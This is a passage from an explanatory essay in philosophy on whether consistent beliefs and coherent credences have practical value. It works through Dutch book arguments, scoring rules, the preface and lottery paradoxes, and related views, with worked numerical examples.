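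But if inconsistent beliefs are useless for deliberation, it is hard to see how Tom could deliberate about which way out to take. Erik Olsson raised a similar objection, and in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, Levi (2003) conceded that a person cannot deliberately decide to leave the inconsistent state and must instead follow a routine they set up while their beliefs were still consistent.

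Tamminga also points out that, oddly, someone whose beliefs supposedly include every claim still seems able to remember what they believed before and to judge which beliefs are worth keeping. This suggests that real people with contradictory beliefs are not in the state that Levi describes. Tom has contradictory beliefs about a train, but he still knows not to walk home along the motorway. Levi's argument shows why people who drew every conclusion from their beliefs would need consistent beliefs, but it has much less force for people who draw only a few conclusions.

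### The Dutch book argument

The best-known practical argument concerns credences. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), and de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out four premises:

1. A person's credences match the prices at which they would buy or sell bets.
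2. If those prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.
3. If there is such a set of bets, a bookmaker could make the person lose money whatever happens.
4. Anyone who is open to such a loss is irrational.

The conclusion is that people whose credences break the laws of probability are irrational.

The second premise is a mathematical theorem. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. By the first premise, she thinks £0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays £1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both:

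| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | +£0.40 | −£0.60 |
| Bet on no rain | −£0.60 | +£0.40 |
| Total | −£0.20 | −£0.20 |

Anna has paid £1.20 for bets that return exactly £1. If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy bets from her instead. With credences of 0.6 and 0.2, she would sell both bets for a total of £0.80 and then pay out £1.

Breaches of the other laws are just as easy to exploit. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will rain or snow would buy a bet on rain for £0.70 and sell a bet on rain or snow for £0.60, which leaves them £0.10 down. If it rains, the two £1 payouts cancel, and if it neither rains nor snows, there are no payouts, so they lose £0.10 either way. If it snows without raining, they lose another £1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth would sell, for £0.90, a bet that is certain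 to pay the buyer £1.

A guaranteed loss need not show that a person is incoherent, since she can surely be coherent without knowing exactly what her credences are. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani imagines that Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of only 0.8 that this is her credence. A bookmaker who knew her credences could pay her £0.80 for a bet on which she owes £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. Since it is, she would be sure to lose £0.20.

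Mahtani's solution draws on the definition of logical inconsistency, by which sentences are inconsistent if they cannot all be true, whatever their non-logical words mean. Mahtani proposes that bets show someone to be incoherent only if they would lose money whatever their non-logical words meant. Anna's bets would still lose if "rain" meant sunshine, but Charlotte's bet would win if "credence" had a suitably different meaning, so it does not show that she is incoherent.

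### Betting on all-or-nothing beliefs

Philosophers have recently extended the argument from credences to beliefs. Following Rothschild, Rooyakkers (2025) supposes in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* that someone who believes a claim will pay up to a fixed price, above £0.50, for a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. If the price is £0.60, someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't will pay £1.20 for two bets that return £1 in total, losing £0.20 as Anna did.

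Larger inconsistent sets, such as the seven beliefs about the die, can avoid a certain loss at some prices. At £0.80 per bet, someone who holds all seven beliefs pays £5.60. Six of the bets must win, returning £6, so this person is certain to gain £0.40. At £0.90 per bet, they would pay £6.30 and be certain to lose £0.30.

Rothschild proved that a bookmaker cannot guarantee a win if some coherent set of credences gives every claim the person believes a value at or above the betting price, and every other claim a value at or below it. The chances for a fair die meet this condition when the price is £0.80. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to avoid direct contradictions, but not a reason to avoid every inconsistent set of beliefs.

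### Why coherent credences are safe

The Dutch book argument would give nobody a reason to be coherent if coherent people were equally exposed to guaranteed losses. Hájek notes that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey them, because people who obey them die too. The argument therefore needs the converse theorem that if a person's betting prices obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Kemeny and Lehman proved it independently in 1955.

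Each bet at such a price has an expected value of zero by the person's own credences. If the credences are coherent, the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so it is also zero. A set that lost money in every possible case would have an expected value below zero, so no set of these bets can do that. For example, if Anna's credences were 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, she would pay exactly £1 in total for a pair of bets that returns exactly £1.

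The theorem has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Kemeny and Lehman considered only finite numbers of bets. With infinitely many bets, or bets at different times, a bookmaker can sometimes guarantee a win against people whose credences obey the basic laws.

### Would anyone actually lose money?

Anna can avoid the loss by declining the bets, and she may never meet a bookmaker who offers them. The mere possibility of a loss is not enough to make her credences irrational. Hájek points out that only people who go to Venice can die a painful death there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away.

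Someone can face a sure loss even when no bookmaker is trying to exploit them. Suppose Anna keeps a shop. She can buy umbrellas for £55 and sell them for £100 if it rains, and she can buy ice cream for £55 and sell it for £100 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.6 in each kind of weather, she expects to make £5 on each purchase, so she makes both. She spends £110 and takes in £100 whatever the weather. She could avoid the loss by considering the two purchases together, but she might never think of doing so. Only experiments can show how often real people lose money this way.

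Incoherent credences can also produce a sure gain. If someone buys both weather bets from Anna at her prices, she receives £1.20 and pays out only £1. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". It does not cancel the Dutch book argument, because people also accept bets that they consider better than fair. Someone with coherent credences of 0.5 in each kind of weather would sell both bets for £0.60 each and make the same £0.20, but would not buy them at that price. They can therefore have the gain without being open to the loss.

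### Prices that do not match credences

The first premise is doubtful because people's betting prices depend on more than their credences. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it, as Hájek notes. People may also accept bets separately but not together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but would be unwise to accept both and risk having to walk.

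One could replace the money with prizes measured in units of utility, whose values always add up. But utilities are usually defined using a theorem that people with sufficiently orderly preferences act as if they had coherent credences and maximised expected utility. Hájek observes that this theorem is already an argument for coherence, so the bets are unnecessary.

Logical truths cause a different problem. Suppose someone has to post a price for a bet that pays £1 if a difficult mathematical claim is true, and has no idea whether it is logically true or logically false. An opponent who knows the answer can exploit a price of £0.50, whereas a price of £0 or £1 might be exactly right. Yet a credence of 0.5 may be the most reasonable response to the evidence, in which case the best price differs from the most reasonable credence.

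### How much a sure loss matters

Even a certain loss may be small. As Hájek says, it is better to lose a penny for certain than to have a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. In the HIV example, the person whose credences were incoherent but nearly correct would pay £1.009 for bets that return £1, and so lose less than a penny. Someone who coherently denied that HIV causes AIDS would pay £0.99 for a bet that it does not, and lose all of it.

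The denier's loss is 110 times as large, and raising the stakes would increase both losses in proportion. The denier's loss does not come from a Dutch book, because a bookmaker would need to know the medical facts to be sure of winning. But anyone who cares about money has more reason to avoid it than to avoid the smaller loss. The Dutch book argument concerns only guaranteed losses, which need not be the most damaging.

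Beliefs can also have bad consequences without being faulty as beliefs. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture people for having incoherent credences. In that world it would be prudent to be coherent, but the torture would not show that incoherent credences are faulty as credences. Similarly, the fact that a bookmaker can win money from someone with incoherent credences doesn't obviously show that those credences are faulty.

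### Bets as evidence of a fault in the credences

Many defenders of the argument reply that the bookmaker only illustrates a fault Anna already has. Brian Skyrms finds this idea in Ramsey, who wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Anna's two bets on the weather together guarantee her £1. She values them at £1.20 in total if she considers them one at a time, but she values a pound coin at £1. Even if she never bets, she gives two different values to the same thing when deciding what to do, which Brad Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency".

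On this reading, it doesn't matter that she can refuse the bets, but we must still assume that the two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. The reading also doesn't fit every incoherent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who is equally confident of every claim is incoherent, even though they give equivalent claims the same value.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that a fault in someone's credences cannot just be a fault in their preferences. A being could have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If such a being were more confident of rain than of rain or snow, its credences would be faulty, although they could never lead it to make a bad choice.

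In Christensen's version of the argument, credences "sanction" certain bets as fair. Someone with a credence of two thirds should, other things being equal, consider a bet at two-to-one odds fair, whether or not they want to take it. If pure reasoning is enough to find a set of bets at certain odds that guarantees a loss, something is wrong with those odds. And if one person's credences sanction all of those odds, something is wrong with the credences. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for coherence, not as a proof.

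The argument depends on whose credences they are. Suppose a husband has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and his wife has a credence of 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker can sell each of them a bet and take £0.20 from their joint account, though neither is irrational. Hájek reports that Christensen uses a comparison of this kind to argue that one person's credences at different times need not agree. But the bets alone cannot explain why one person's credences at a single time should fit together when a couple's need not, because the loss is the same in both cases.

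The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Christensen has removed preferences from the argument, because a credence sanctions a bet only for someone who values the prize in a certain way. Christensen later argued that incoherent credences are defective in "simple agents", who care only about money, and concluded that they are defective in everyone. But the defect in a simple agent might lie in the combination of credences and preferences, in which case the same credences could be harmless in someone with different preferences.

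### Does this reading give up the connection with action?

Skyrms and Armendt still connect coherence with action, since they locate the fault in how a person evaluates options. But they no longer think coherence gets its value from preventing losses, so they would find the same fault in Anna even if she prospered.

Christensen gives up the connection between consistency and successful action. On this view, the bets are evidence of a fault in a person's beliefs, and the fault would exist even if nobody acted on it. If the argument works, it supports the view that coherence is required whatever a person's goals are.

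Those who think consistency matters only as a means to our goals therefore need the literal version of the argument, even though it leaves uncertain who will lose money and how much. On that version, coherence is worth whatever money it saves. It would save Anna £10 each time she stocks her shop, but it would save nothing for the man with two beliefs about the length of a river unless someone offered him a bet on it.

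## How accuracy and practical success are connected

Arguments from accuracy and arguments from practical success rule out the same credences. De Finetti argued for coherence both from bets and from the Brier score, which measures squared distance from the truth. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, notes that his two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence and extends this result to other scores. The arguments agree because, when people face varied enough decisions, the inaccuracy of a credence measures how much they can expect to lose by acting on it.

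### Inaccuracy as the cost of bad decisions

Mark Schervish proved the underlying theorem in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) explains what it means for the value of accuracy. In the simplest case, someone offers Anna a bet that pays £1 if it rains. She doesn't know the price in advance, and every price from £0 to £1 is equally likely. If her credence in rain is c, she buys the bet whenever the price t is below c.

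We can work out what this credence costs her by comparing her with someone who knows whether it will rain:

- If it rains, the person with foresight buys at any price and gains 1 − t. Anna misses this gain when t is above c. Her expected loss is the integral of 1 − t from c to 1, which is (1 − c)²/2.
- If it stays dry, the person with foresight never buys. Anna buys when t is below c and loses t. Her expected loss is the integral of t from 0 to c, which is c²/2.

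The Brier penalty for a single claim is (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false, so Anna's expected loss is half the penalty.

Suppose her credence is 0.7. If it rains, there is a 30% chance that she turned down the bet because the price was too high, and such bets would have gained her 15p on average, so her expected loss is 4.5p (0.045). If it stays dry, there is a 70% chance that she bought the bet, at an average price of 35p, so her expected loss is 24.5p (0.245).

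The penalty should be the square of the credence's distance from the truth because, as that distance grows, the credence leads to more mistakes, and the additional mistakes are also more expensive. If it rains, lowering the credence from 0.7 to 0.6 makes Anna miss bets that would have gained her 30p to 40p, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 makes her miss bets that would have gained her 80p to 90p.

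Anna also has no reason to exaggerate her confidence. With a credence of 0.7, she expects to lose 10.5p on average. If she bought at every price, as though she were certain of rain, she would expect to lose 15p. A score is strictly proper if people with coherent credences always expect their own credences to score better than any others. The Brier score has this property, but the unsquared measure that Maher proposed does not. Levinstein finds it hard to justify requiring scores to be strictly proper on grounds of accuracy alone. For someone who wants to make good decisions, the requirement follows from the losses that come from acting on the wrong credence.

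These calculations are also relevant to people who never gamble. Levinstein gives the following values for a decision about an umbrella:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |

Leaving the umbrella at home when it rains is 3 units worse than taking it, and carrying it on a dry day is 2 units worse than leaving it, so taking it is better if the credence in rain is above 2/5. A bet that costs 2 and pays 5 if it rains has the same structure, because refusing it when it rains misses a gain of 3 and buying it when it stays dry loses 2. Any choice between two options that depends on whether one claim is true can be redescribed as a bet on that claim.

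The theorem also leads to a practical argument for coherence that doesn't depend on a bookmaker trying to exploit anyone. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek credits this argument to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, and will be offered a bet on each at random prices. Her total expected loss is 10p if it rains and 50p if it doesn't. With coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it would be 9p and 49p. Coherence therefore saves her a penny on average, whether or not it rains. Unlike the loss in a Dutch book, this saving isn't guaranteed. If the bet on rain costs 65p and it doesn't rain, she loses 65p on that bet with a credence of 0.7, whereas with a credence of 0.6 she wouldn't have bought it.

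### Different decisions, different scores

Few people face decisions as evenly spread as Anna's bets. Every choice between two options has a threshold, the credence at which a person should switch from one option to the other. For the umbrella, it is 2/5. Schervish's theorem gives each threshold q a weight m(q), which combines how likely the person is to face a decision with that threshold and how much would then be at stake. The expected loss from a credence c is:

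- the integral of (1 − q)m(q) from c to 1 if the claim is true;
- the integral of q·m(q) from 0 to c if it is false.

Equal weights give a multiple of the Brier score. Any weights that are positive almost everywhere give a strictly proper score, and nearly all strictly proper scores come from some choice of weights.

If decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1 matter most, the appropriate score may be close to the logarithmic one, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence in whatever turns out to be true. Levinstein gives the example of a house that might burn down within a year. Someone with a credence of 0.01 that it will burn down would pay much more for insurance than someone with a credence of 0.0001. If it burns down, their Brier penalties are almost the same (0.980 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. Even the logarithmic score isn't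 quite right, because it also distinguishes between credences of one in a million and one in ten million, which would lead to the same decision about insurance.

For decisions about rain, thresholds near 0.5 matter more. Someone may cancel a picnic if rain is more likely than not, but few people make decisions that depend on whether its probability is above 0.95. The spherical score, another strictly proper score, gives extra weight to thresholds near 0.5.

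The weights can also affect which evidence is worth collecting. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her baseball team will win. She could find out who is pitching, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25. Or she could consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise provides no information. By the Brier score, she should find out who is pitching, because her expected penalty would be 0.1875 instead of 0.2. By the logarithmic score, she should consult the other source, because her expected penalty would be about 0.55 instead of 0.56.

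This gives a practical answer to Bronfman's objection that different scores may recommend different improvements to incoherent credences. The right score for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. But then two people with the same credences and the same evidence may differ in how accurate they are because one is buying insurance and the other is planning a picnic. That result is natural if "accuracy" summarises practical value, but harder to accept if accuracy is closeness to the truth, which should not depend on anyone's plans.

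### When accuracy has no practical use

Levinstein's conclusion applies to people who are "broadly uncertain" about the decisions they will face. Suppose Anna knows that the only decision that will ever depend on her credence in rain is whether to take an umbrella. A credence of 0.41 is then as useful to her as 0.99, because she takes the umbrella at any credence above 2/5. Incoherence need not matter either. If her credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and she relies on the first, she takes the umbrella, just as she would if she made them coherent by lowering the second to 0.4.

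People may also value accuracy on only a few questions. Levinstein observes that we are much more likely to face a decision that depends on rain than one that depends on whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. An overall accuracy score should therefore give much more weight to rain. If a man is certain that no decision will ever depend on the length of a river, that question gets zero weight, and accuracy about it has no practical value for him. If he thinks it has a remote chance of mattering, accuracy has some value, but perhaps not enough to justify looking up the answer.

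Levinstein assumes that all value is ultimately practical, so accuracy is good because it leads to better decisions. Veritists would disagree, because they value accuracy for its own sake. The theorem is compatible with both views, because it shows that two quantities are equal under certain conditions but leaves open whether either explains the value of the other.

Levinstein's derivation also gives no independent reason to be coherent. Levinstein assumes from the start that practically rational people are coherent, since they would otherwise be open to Dutch books. Pettigrew's argument avoids this assumption by considering each credence separately, but it covers only choices between two options that depend on a single claim. Many decisions involve several possible outcomes. Konek points out that incoherent credences then give no definite expected value for an option, so it is unclear what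 someone with such credences would choose.

### Useful falsehoods

Levinstein also assumes that a person's credence in a claim doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and that the credence itself brings the person no direct benefit. Neither assumption always holds. A patient's confidence that she will recover may help her recover, and a man may be happier if he believes his colleagues like him. In such cases a belief can be useful without being accurate.

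The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a broader challenge in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He argued that true beliefs need not be the most useful, even when beliefs affect the world only by guiding action. In one of his examples, a man knows when his flight leaves, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left an hour later, he would have missed it and survived.

But the man also falsely believed that the plane would arrive safely. If he had been right about that too, he would have stayed at home. The example shows that a true belief can do harm in combination with a false one, but not that someone who knew everything relevant would do better to be mistaken. In Anna's case, if it rains, being certain of rain is at least as good as any other credence, whatever the price of the bet.

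Stich's point is also hard to use. The man could not have planned to be wrong about the departure time to save his life, because he would have had to know about the crash, and then he could have stayed off the plane. The online essay *My Kind of Pragmatism* makes the related point that people need some background model of the world to judge whether a belief would be useful, and they will often misjudge this if the model is badly wrong. This reply is weaker in the patient's case, since a doctor with accurate beliefs could know that the patient would benefit from too much optimism.

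Stich also made an argument about what truth is. Whether a belief is true depends on which fact it is about, and philosophers could match beliefs with facts in many ways. Stich argued that the ordinary way is largely a product of tradition. Another way might count different beliefs as "true", and those might be more useful than the ones we now call true. Someone who wants truth only for its usefulness would need a reason to prefer the ordinary kind of truth.

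### Ramsey on truth and success

Ramsey's account of belief suggests such a reason. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), Ramsey discusses a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. For Ramsey, this makes the chicken's attitude a belief that they are poisonous. A belief is therefore true exactly when the actions based on it succeed. Philosophers who developed the idea call it success semantics.

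If this is right, tradition alone does not determine which facts our beliefs are about. A belief is about something partly because of the connection between truth and success, so true beliefs could not be useless in general. This connection also shows what is wrong with contradictory beliefs, such as Tom's about the last train. Actions based on either belief succeed under some conditions, but a plan that needs both to be true cannot work under any.

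People act on many beliefs at once, so the success of an action shows little about any one of them. The man's belief about his flight was true, but he also relied on the belief that the plane was safe. Success also depends on skill, since an archer who knows exactly where the target is can still miss. On a more careful version of the account, an action succeeds if all the beliefs it relies on are true, including beliefs about what the person is able to do.

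Stich's cases remain possible on this version, because people never have only true beliefs. Ramsey's account supports a general policy of seeking the truth about matters on which one will act. It gives little support to seeking the truth about the river unless, as the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues, true beliefs are useful for any goal.

### Does becoming less incoherent help?

The arguments so far compare incoherent credences with fully coherent ones, which nobody has. People have opinions about thousands of related claims and cannot check them all. If coherence were valuable only when complete, a partial improvement might be wasted effort.

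In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain how to measure partial improvements. They identify something valuable about coherent credences, such as immunity to Dutch books, and look for a measure of distance from coherence on which people gain more of this value as the distance shrinks. If no bet has a stake above £1, the most a bookmaker can be sure of winning from someone equals the smallest total change that would make their credences coherent. Anna's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain add up to 0.8, so she would have to change them by at least 0.2 in total to make them coherent, and a bookmaker can be sure of winning £0.20 from her.

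De Bona and Staffel also showed that there is always some way of moving toward coherence that reduces this loss and is certain to improve accuracy. Here is what happens if Anna raises both credences equally:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Brier penalty if it rains | Brier penalty if it does not | Largest sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 1.000 | £0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.985 | £0.10 |
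| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 | £0 |

Moving halfway removes half of the sure loss and provides three quarters of the improvement in accuracy. So Anna can benefit even if she never becomes fully coherent.

Other ways of becoming coherent also prevent a Dutch book, but they may not guarantee greater accuracy, as the doctor's repair in the HIV example showed.

### Is exploitability the right measure of practical value?

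Konek objects that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster will make much better decisions.

Someone can even become less exploitable while making worse decisions. Joshua knows that a biased coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. The ones that match his evidence are 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows what happens if he moves halfway toward each:

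| Joshua's credences in heads and tails | Largest sure loss on £1 bets | Expected Brier penalty, given the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 (original) | £0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (halfway to 0.5 and 0.5) | £0.30 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 (halfway to 0.2 and 0.8) | £0.30 | 0.41 |

Either move halves the sure loss, but following the evidence is expected to improve his accuracy much more.

The same is true of his decisions. Suppose Joshua must choose between a safe option, worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and a risky option, worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the chances, the risky option has an expected value of 4.6 and the safe one 3.8, and the risky option is better whenever the probability of heads is below one third. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he correctly chooses the risky option. If he moves all the way to 0.5 in heads and 0.5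 in tails, he chooses the safe option, although nobody can now make a Dutch book against him.

Konek therefore proposes measuring practical value by how far a person's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions they might face. By Schervish's theorem, this measure is a strictly proper score. Konek adds that the average should take into account how likely the person is to face each decision. Basing it only on how much they care about each decision would be wishful thinking, because they might never face the ones they care about most.

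With this change, it is no longer certain that one adjustment can improve both accuracy and practical value. Konek gives the example of credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. They add up to 1.1, so the person might reduce both slightly. Whether this is sure to help depends on the relative size of the reductions. From Konek's formulas, one can calculate how large the reduction in the 0.2 must be, as a multiple of the reduction in the 0.9:

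| Score | Smallest multiple | Largest multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Brier | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Spherical | 0.38 | 0.85 |

If the Brier score measures accuracy and the logarithmic score measures practical value, equal reductions are certain to improve both. But if one is measured by the logarithmic score and the other by the spherical score, no small adjustment is certain to improve both, because the ranges of adjustments certain to improve each score don't overlap.

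Konek shows that a suitable adjustment exists whenever the two scores are similar enough, but admits to having no full defence of the assumption that they are. The proof also covers only a claim and its negation. The problem doesn't arise for a thorough pragmatist like Levinstein, who takes accuracy to be expected practical value, so that there is only one score. On the view that truth has a value of its own, accuracy and practical success can conflict, even when someone is only trying to become more coherent.

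### Luck and comparisons between people

If being less incoherent is better, we might expect to rank people by how incoherent they are. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic argues that such rankings can depend on luck. Babic accepts that reducing incoherence makes people less exploitable, and objects only to the accuracy-based defence of reducing it.

In the example, two people, here called Ruth and Sam, are unsure how biased a coin is. Each person's credences form a curve over the possible chances of tails, from 0 to 1, and are coherent only if the area under the curve is 1. The area under Sam's curve is π, or about 3.14. Ruth's curve rises so steeply toward certain tails that its area is infinite, so she is more incoherent than Sam. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their curve by the probability of the result. Sam's area becomes about 1.57 whichever way the coin lands.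 Ruth's stays infinite if it lands tails but becomes exactly 1 if it lands heads, which makes her perfectly coherent. Since both respond to the toss in the same way, Babic thinks the result should not change which of them we consider more rational.

The example depends on how they update. Normally, a person would rescale the curve after the toss to make its area 1 again. Without this step, even a curve that began flat and coherent would have an area of one half after tails. Babic recognises the problem but argues that rescaling would erase the differences in incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure.

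De Bona and Staffel conclude instead that incoherent people need a better rule for updating. They recommend that people plan updates that add as little as possible to the sure loss they already risk. To adapt their example, suppose Jane has a credence of 0.4 that it will snow and her train will be late, 0.4 that it will snow and her train will be on time, and 0.9 that it will snow. These are incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. It still seems better for her to plan to have a credence of 0.5 that the train will be late if she learns that it is snowing, rather than 0.3, since she considered the two outcomes equally likely.

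Their rule gives coherent credences after the update, so it avoids reversals like Ruth and Sam's. But if a single piece of evidence can remove all of someone's incoherence, it is less clear why it mattered how incoherent they were before. Babic suspects that it only matters whether a person's credences can be made coherent by rescaling.

Comparisons between people are difficult even without new evidence. Suppose one person has credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, and another has credences of 0.2 and 0.7. The first pair adds up to 1.2 and the second to 0.9, so the second person is less incoherent. If it rains, though, the second person's Brier penalty is 1.13 and the first person's is 0.10. De Bona and Staffel's result does not apply to these two people, because neither could reach the other's credences by moving directly toward the nearest coherent ones.

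The second person still does better in one respect. If we measure incoherence by the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences, it equals the largest improvement in the Brier penalty that a person could be certain of making. This is 0.02 for the first person and 0.005 for the second, so the first person is missing a larger sure improvement. Similarly, someone who overpays for a coat by £90 makes a worse mistake than someone who overpays by £1, even if the first coat turns out to be the better purchase.

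It is doubtful that this makes the second person's beliefs better. The coat comparison supports a judgement about how well people used the options they had. Someone who values only accuracy has no obvious reason to prefer the second person's credences, which may be much further from the truth. Nor does someone who values only successful action, since the first person will usually make better decisions if it rains.

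## Reasonable beliefs that cannot all be true

The dominance argument rules out direct contradictions, but not every larger set of inconsistent beliefs. In the preface paradox and the lottery paradox, someone knows that at least one of their beliefs is false, doesn't know which, and seems to have good reason to keep them all. They have not overlooked anything, so pointing out the inconsistency would not help.

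### An author who expects mistakes

Authors often write in a preface that any remaining errors are their own. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) pointed out that some go further and say, often sincerely, that there are bound to be errors.

Suppose Nadia has written a history book and believes every claim in it, having checked each one. But she checked her earlier books just as carefully, and readers found mistakes in all of them, so she also believes that at least one claim in the new book is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, her belief about errors is false. Yet her past mistakes give her good reason to expect another, and Makinson describes such an author as "being rational though inconsistent".

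If Nadia's book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should be about 95% confident that the book contains an error, and she can expect about three. With 459 claims, she should be about 99% confident that there is an error, which is as confident as she is of any single claim. These figures depend on the claims being independent. If they all relied on one archive, they might be either all true or all false, and the probability that all were true could be as high as 99%. But all of Nadia's earlier books contained mistakes, so she has little reason to think that her claims are linked in this way.

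*Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) considers how such an author could become consistent. She could stop believing that there is an error, but then she would be ignoring her record. She could cut claims until she could reasonably expect the rest to all be true, but Nadia would have to cut 278 of her 300 claims to have an 80% chance of this. Or she could check everything again, which is worth doing for a while, but each round takes more time and finds fewer mistakes.

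In 1965, Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. This oddly implies that she ought to change her beliefs even though nothing is wrong with any of them. The later paper is instead about when it is reasonable to keep an inconsistent set.

### The lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If high probability is ever enough for belief, it is reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. But it is also reasonable to believe that one ticket will win.

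As Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, explains, three attractive principles conflict here:

- It is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold close to 1.
- If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction, the single claim that both are true.
- It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

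A person who conjoined their beliefs about the individual tickets would believe that no ticket will win. If they added their belief that one will win, they would believe a contradiction. Kyburg rejected the conjunction principle and jokingly called insistence on it "conjunctivitis". Ryan reports in *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency* that Peter Klein and Richard Foley gave the same answer for justified belief. David Christensen also holds that logic constrains credences but does not require all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent. On these views, the person has inconsistent beliefs but does not believe any contradiction.

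### What consistency would cost

A lottery with 100 tickets is large enough to show what consistency would cost someone who cares only about truth. Ben believes of each ticket that it will lose, and he also believes that one will win. Each true belief scores 1 and each false one −w. Here are his options, with w = 4 as an example:

| What Ben believes | Consistent? | Score | Score if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
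| Each ticket will lose, and one will win | No | 100 − w | 96 |
| The same, but with no belief about ticket 100 | Yes | 99.01 − 0.99w (expected) | 95.05 (expected) |
| Each ticket will lose | Yes | 99 − w | 95 |
| One ticket will win | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Whichever ticket wins, his inconsistent set contains 100 truths and one error, so it scores 100 − w. If he drops his belief about ticket 100, there is a 1% chance that he has removed the error and scores 100. Otherwise he has dropped a truth and kept the error, so he scores 99 − w. His expected score is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (99 − w), or 99.01 − 0.99w, which is lower than 100 − w unless w is at least 99. His remaining beliefs also entail that ticket 100 will win, which is 99% likely to be false.

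If Ben instead drops his belief that one ticket will win, his beliefs become consistent, but he gives up one that is certain to be true. He then scores one point less whatever happens, so his inconsistent beliefs dominate this consistent set.

Suspending judgement about every ticket is better only if w is above 99. A penalty that high means believing a claim only when its probability is above 0.99. With Kyburg's million tickets, w would have to be above 999,999. For any finite penalty, some lottery is large enough to make the inconsistent beliefs better. Only an infinite penalty would always make consistency better, and someone who applied it would believe only what was certain.

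This calculation counts only truth and error, so it cannot show that consistency has no value of its own. With w = 4, Ben would do better to drop his belief about ticket 100 if consistency were worth more than 0.95, slightly less than one true belief. But he would have no reason to choose that ticket over any other. Those who think consistency has final value have to explain why such an arbitrary change would improve his beliefs.

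### Why a direct contradiction is different

Someone who believes both a claim and its negation has only one true belief and one false one, whereas Ben has 100 true beliefs and one false one.

The number of beliefs matters because, if several claims cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With two such claims, at least one has a 50% or greater chance of being false, so the evidence cannot strongly support both. With three, that minimum chance falls to one third. With 100, each claim can be 99% likely to be true. If people believe only claims that are more than 80% likely to be true, it takes at least six beliefs to make an inconsistent set.

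In the later paper, Makinson remarks that the lottery paradox is less convincing with a dozen tickets, or even a hundred, than with a million. He suggests tolerating a known inconsistency if no small group of the beliefs is inconsistent on its own and the inconsistency would be hard to remove. Nadia meets both conditions, but Tom meets neither, since he has only two conflicting beliefs about the last train and can check a timetable.

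### Easwaran and Fitelson's replacement for consistency

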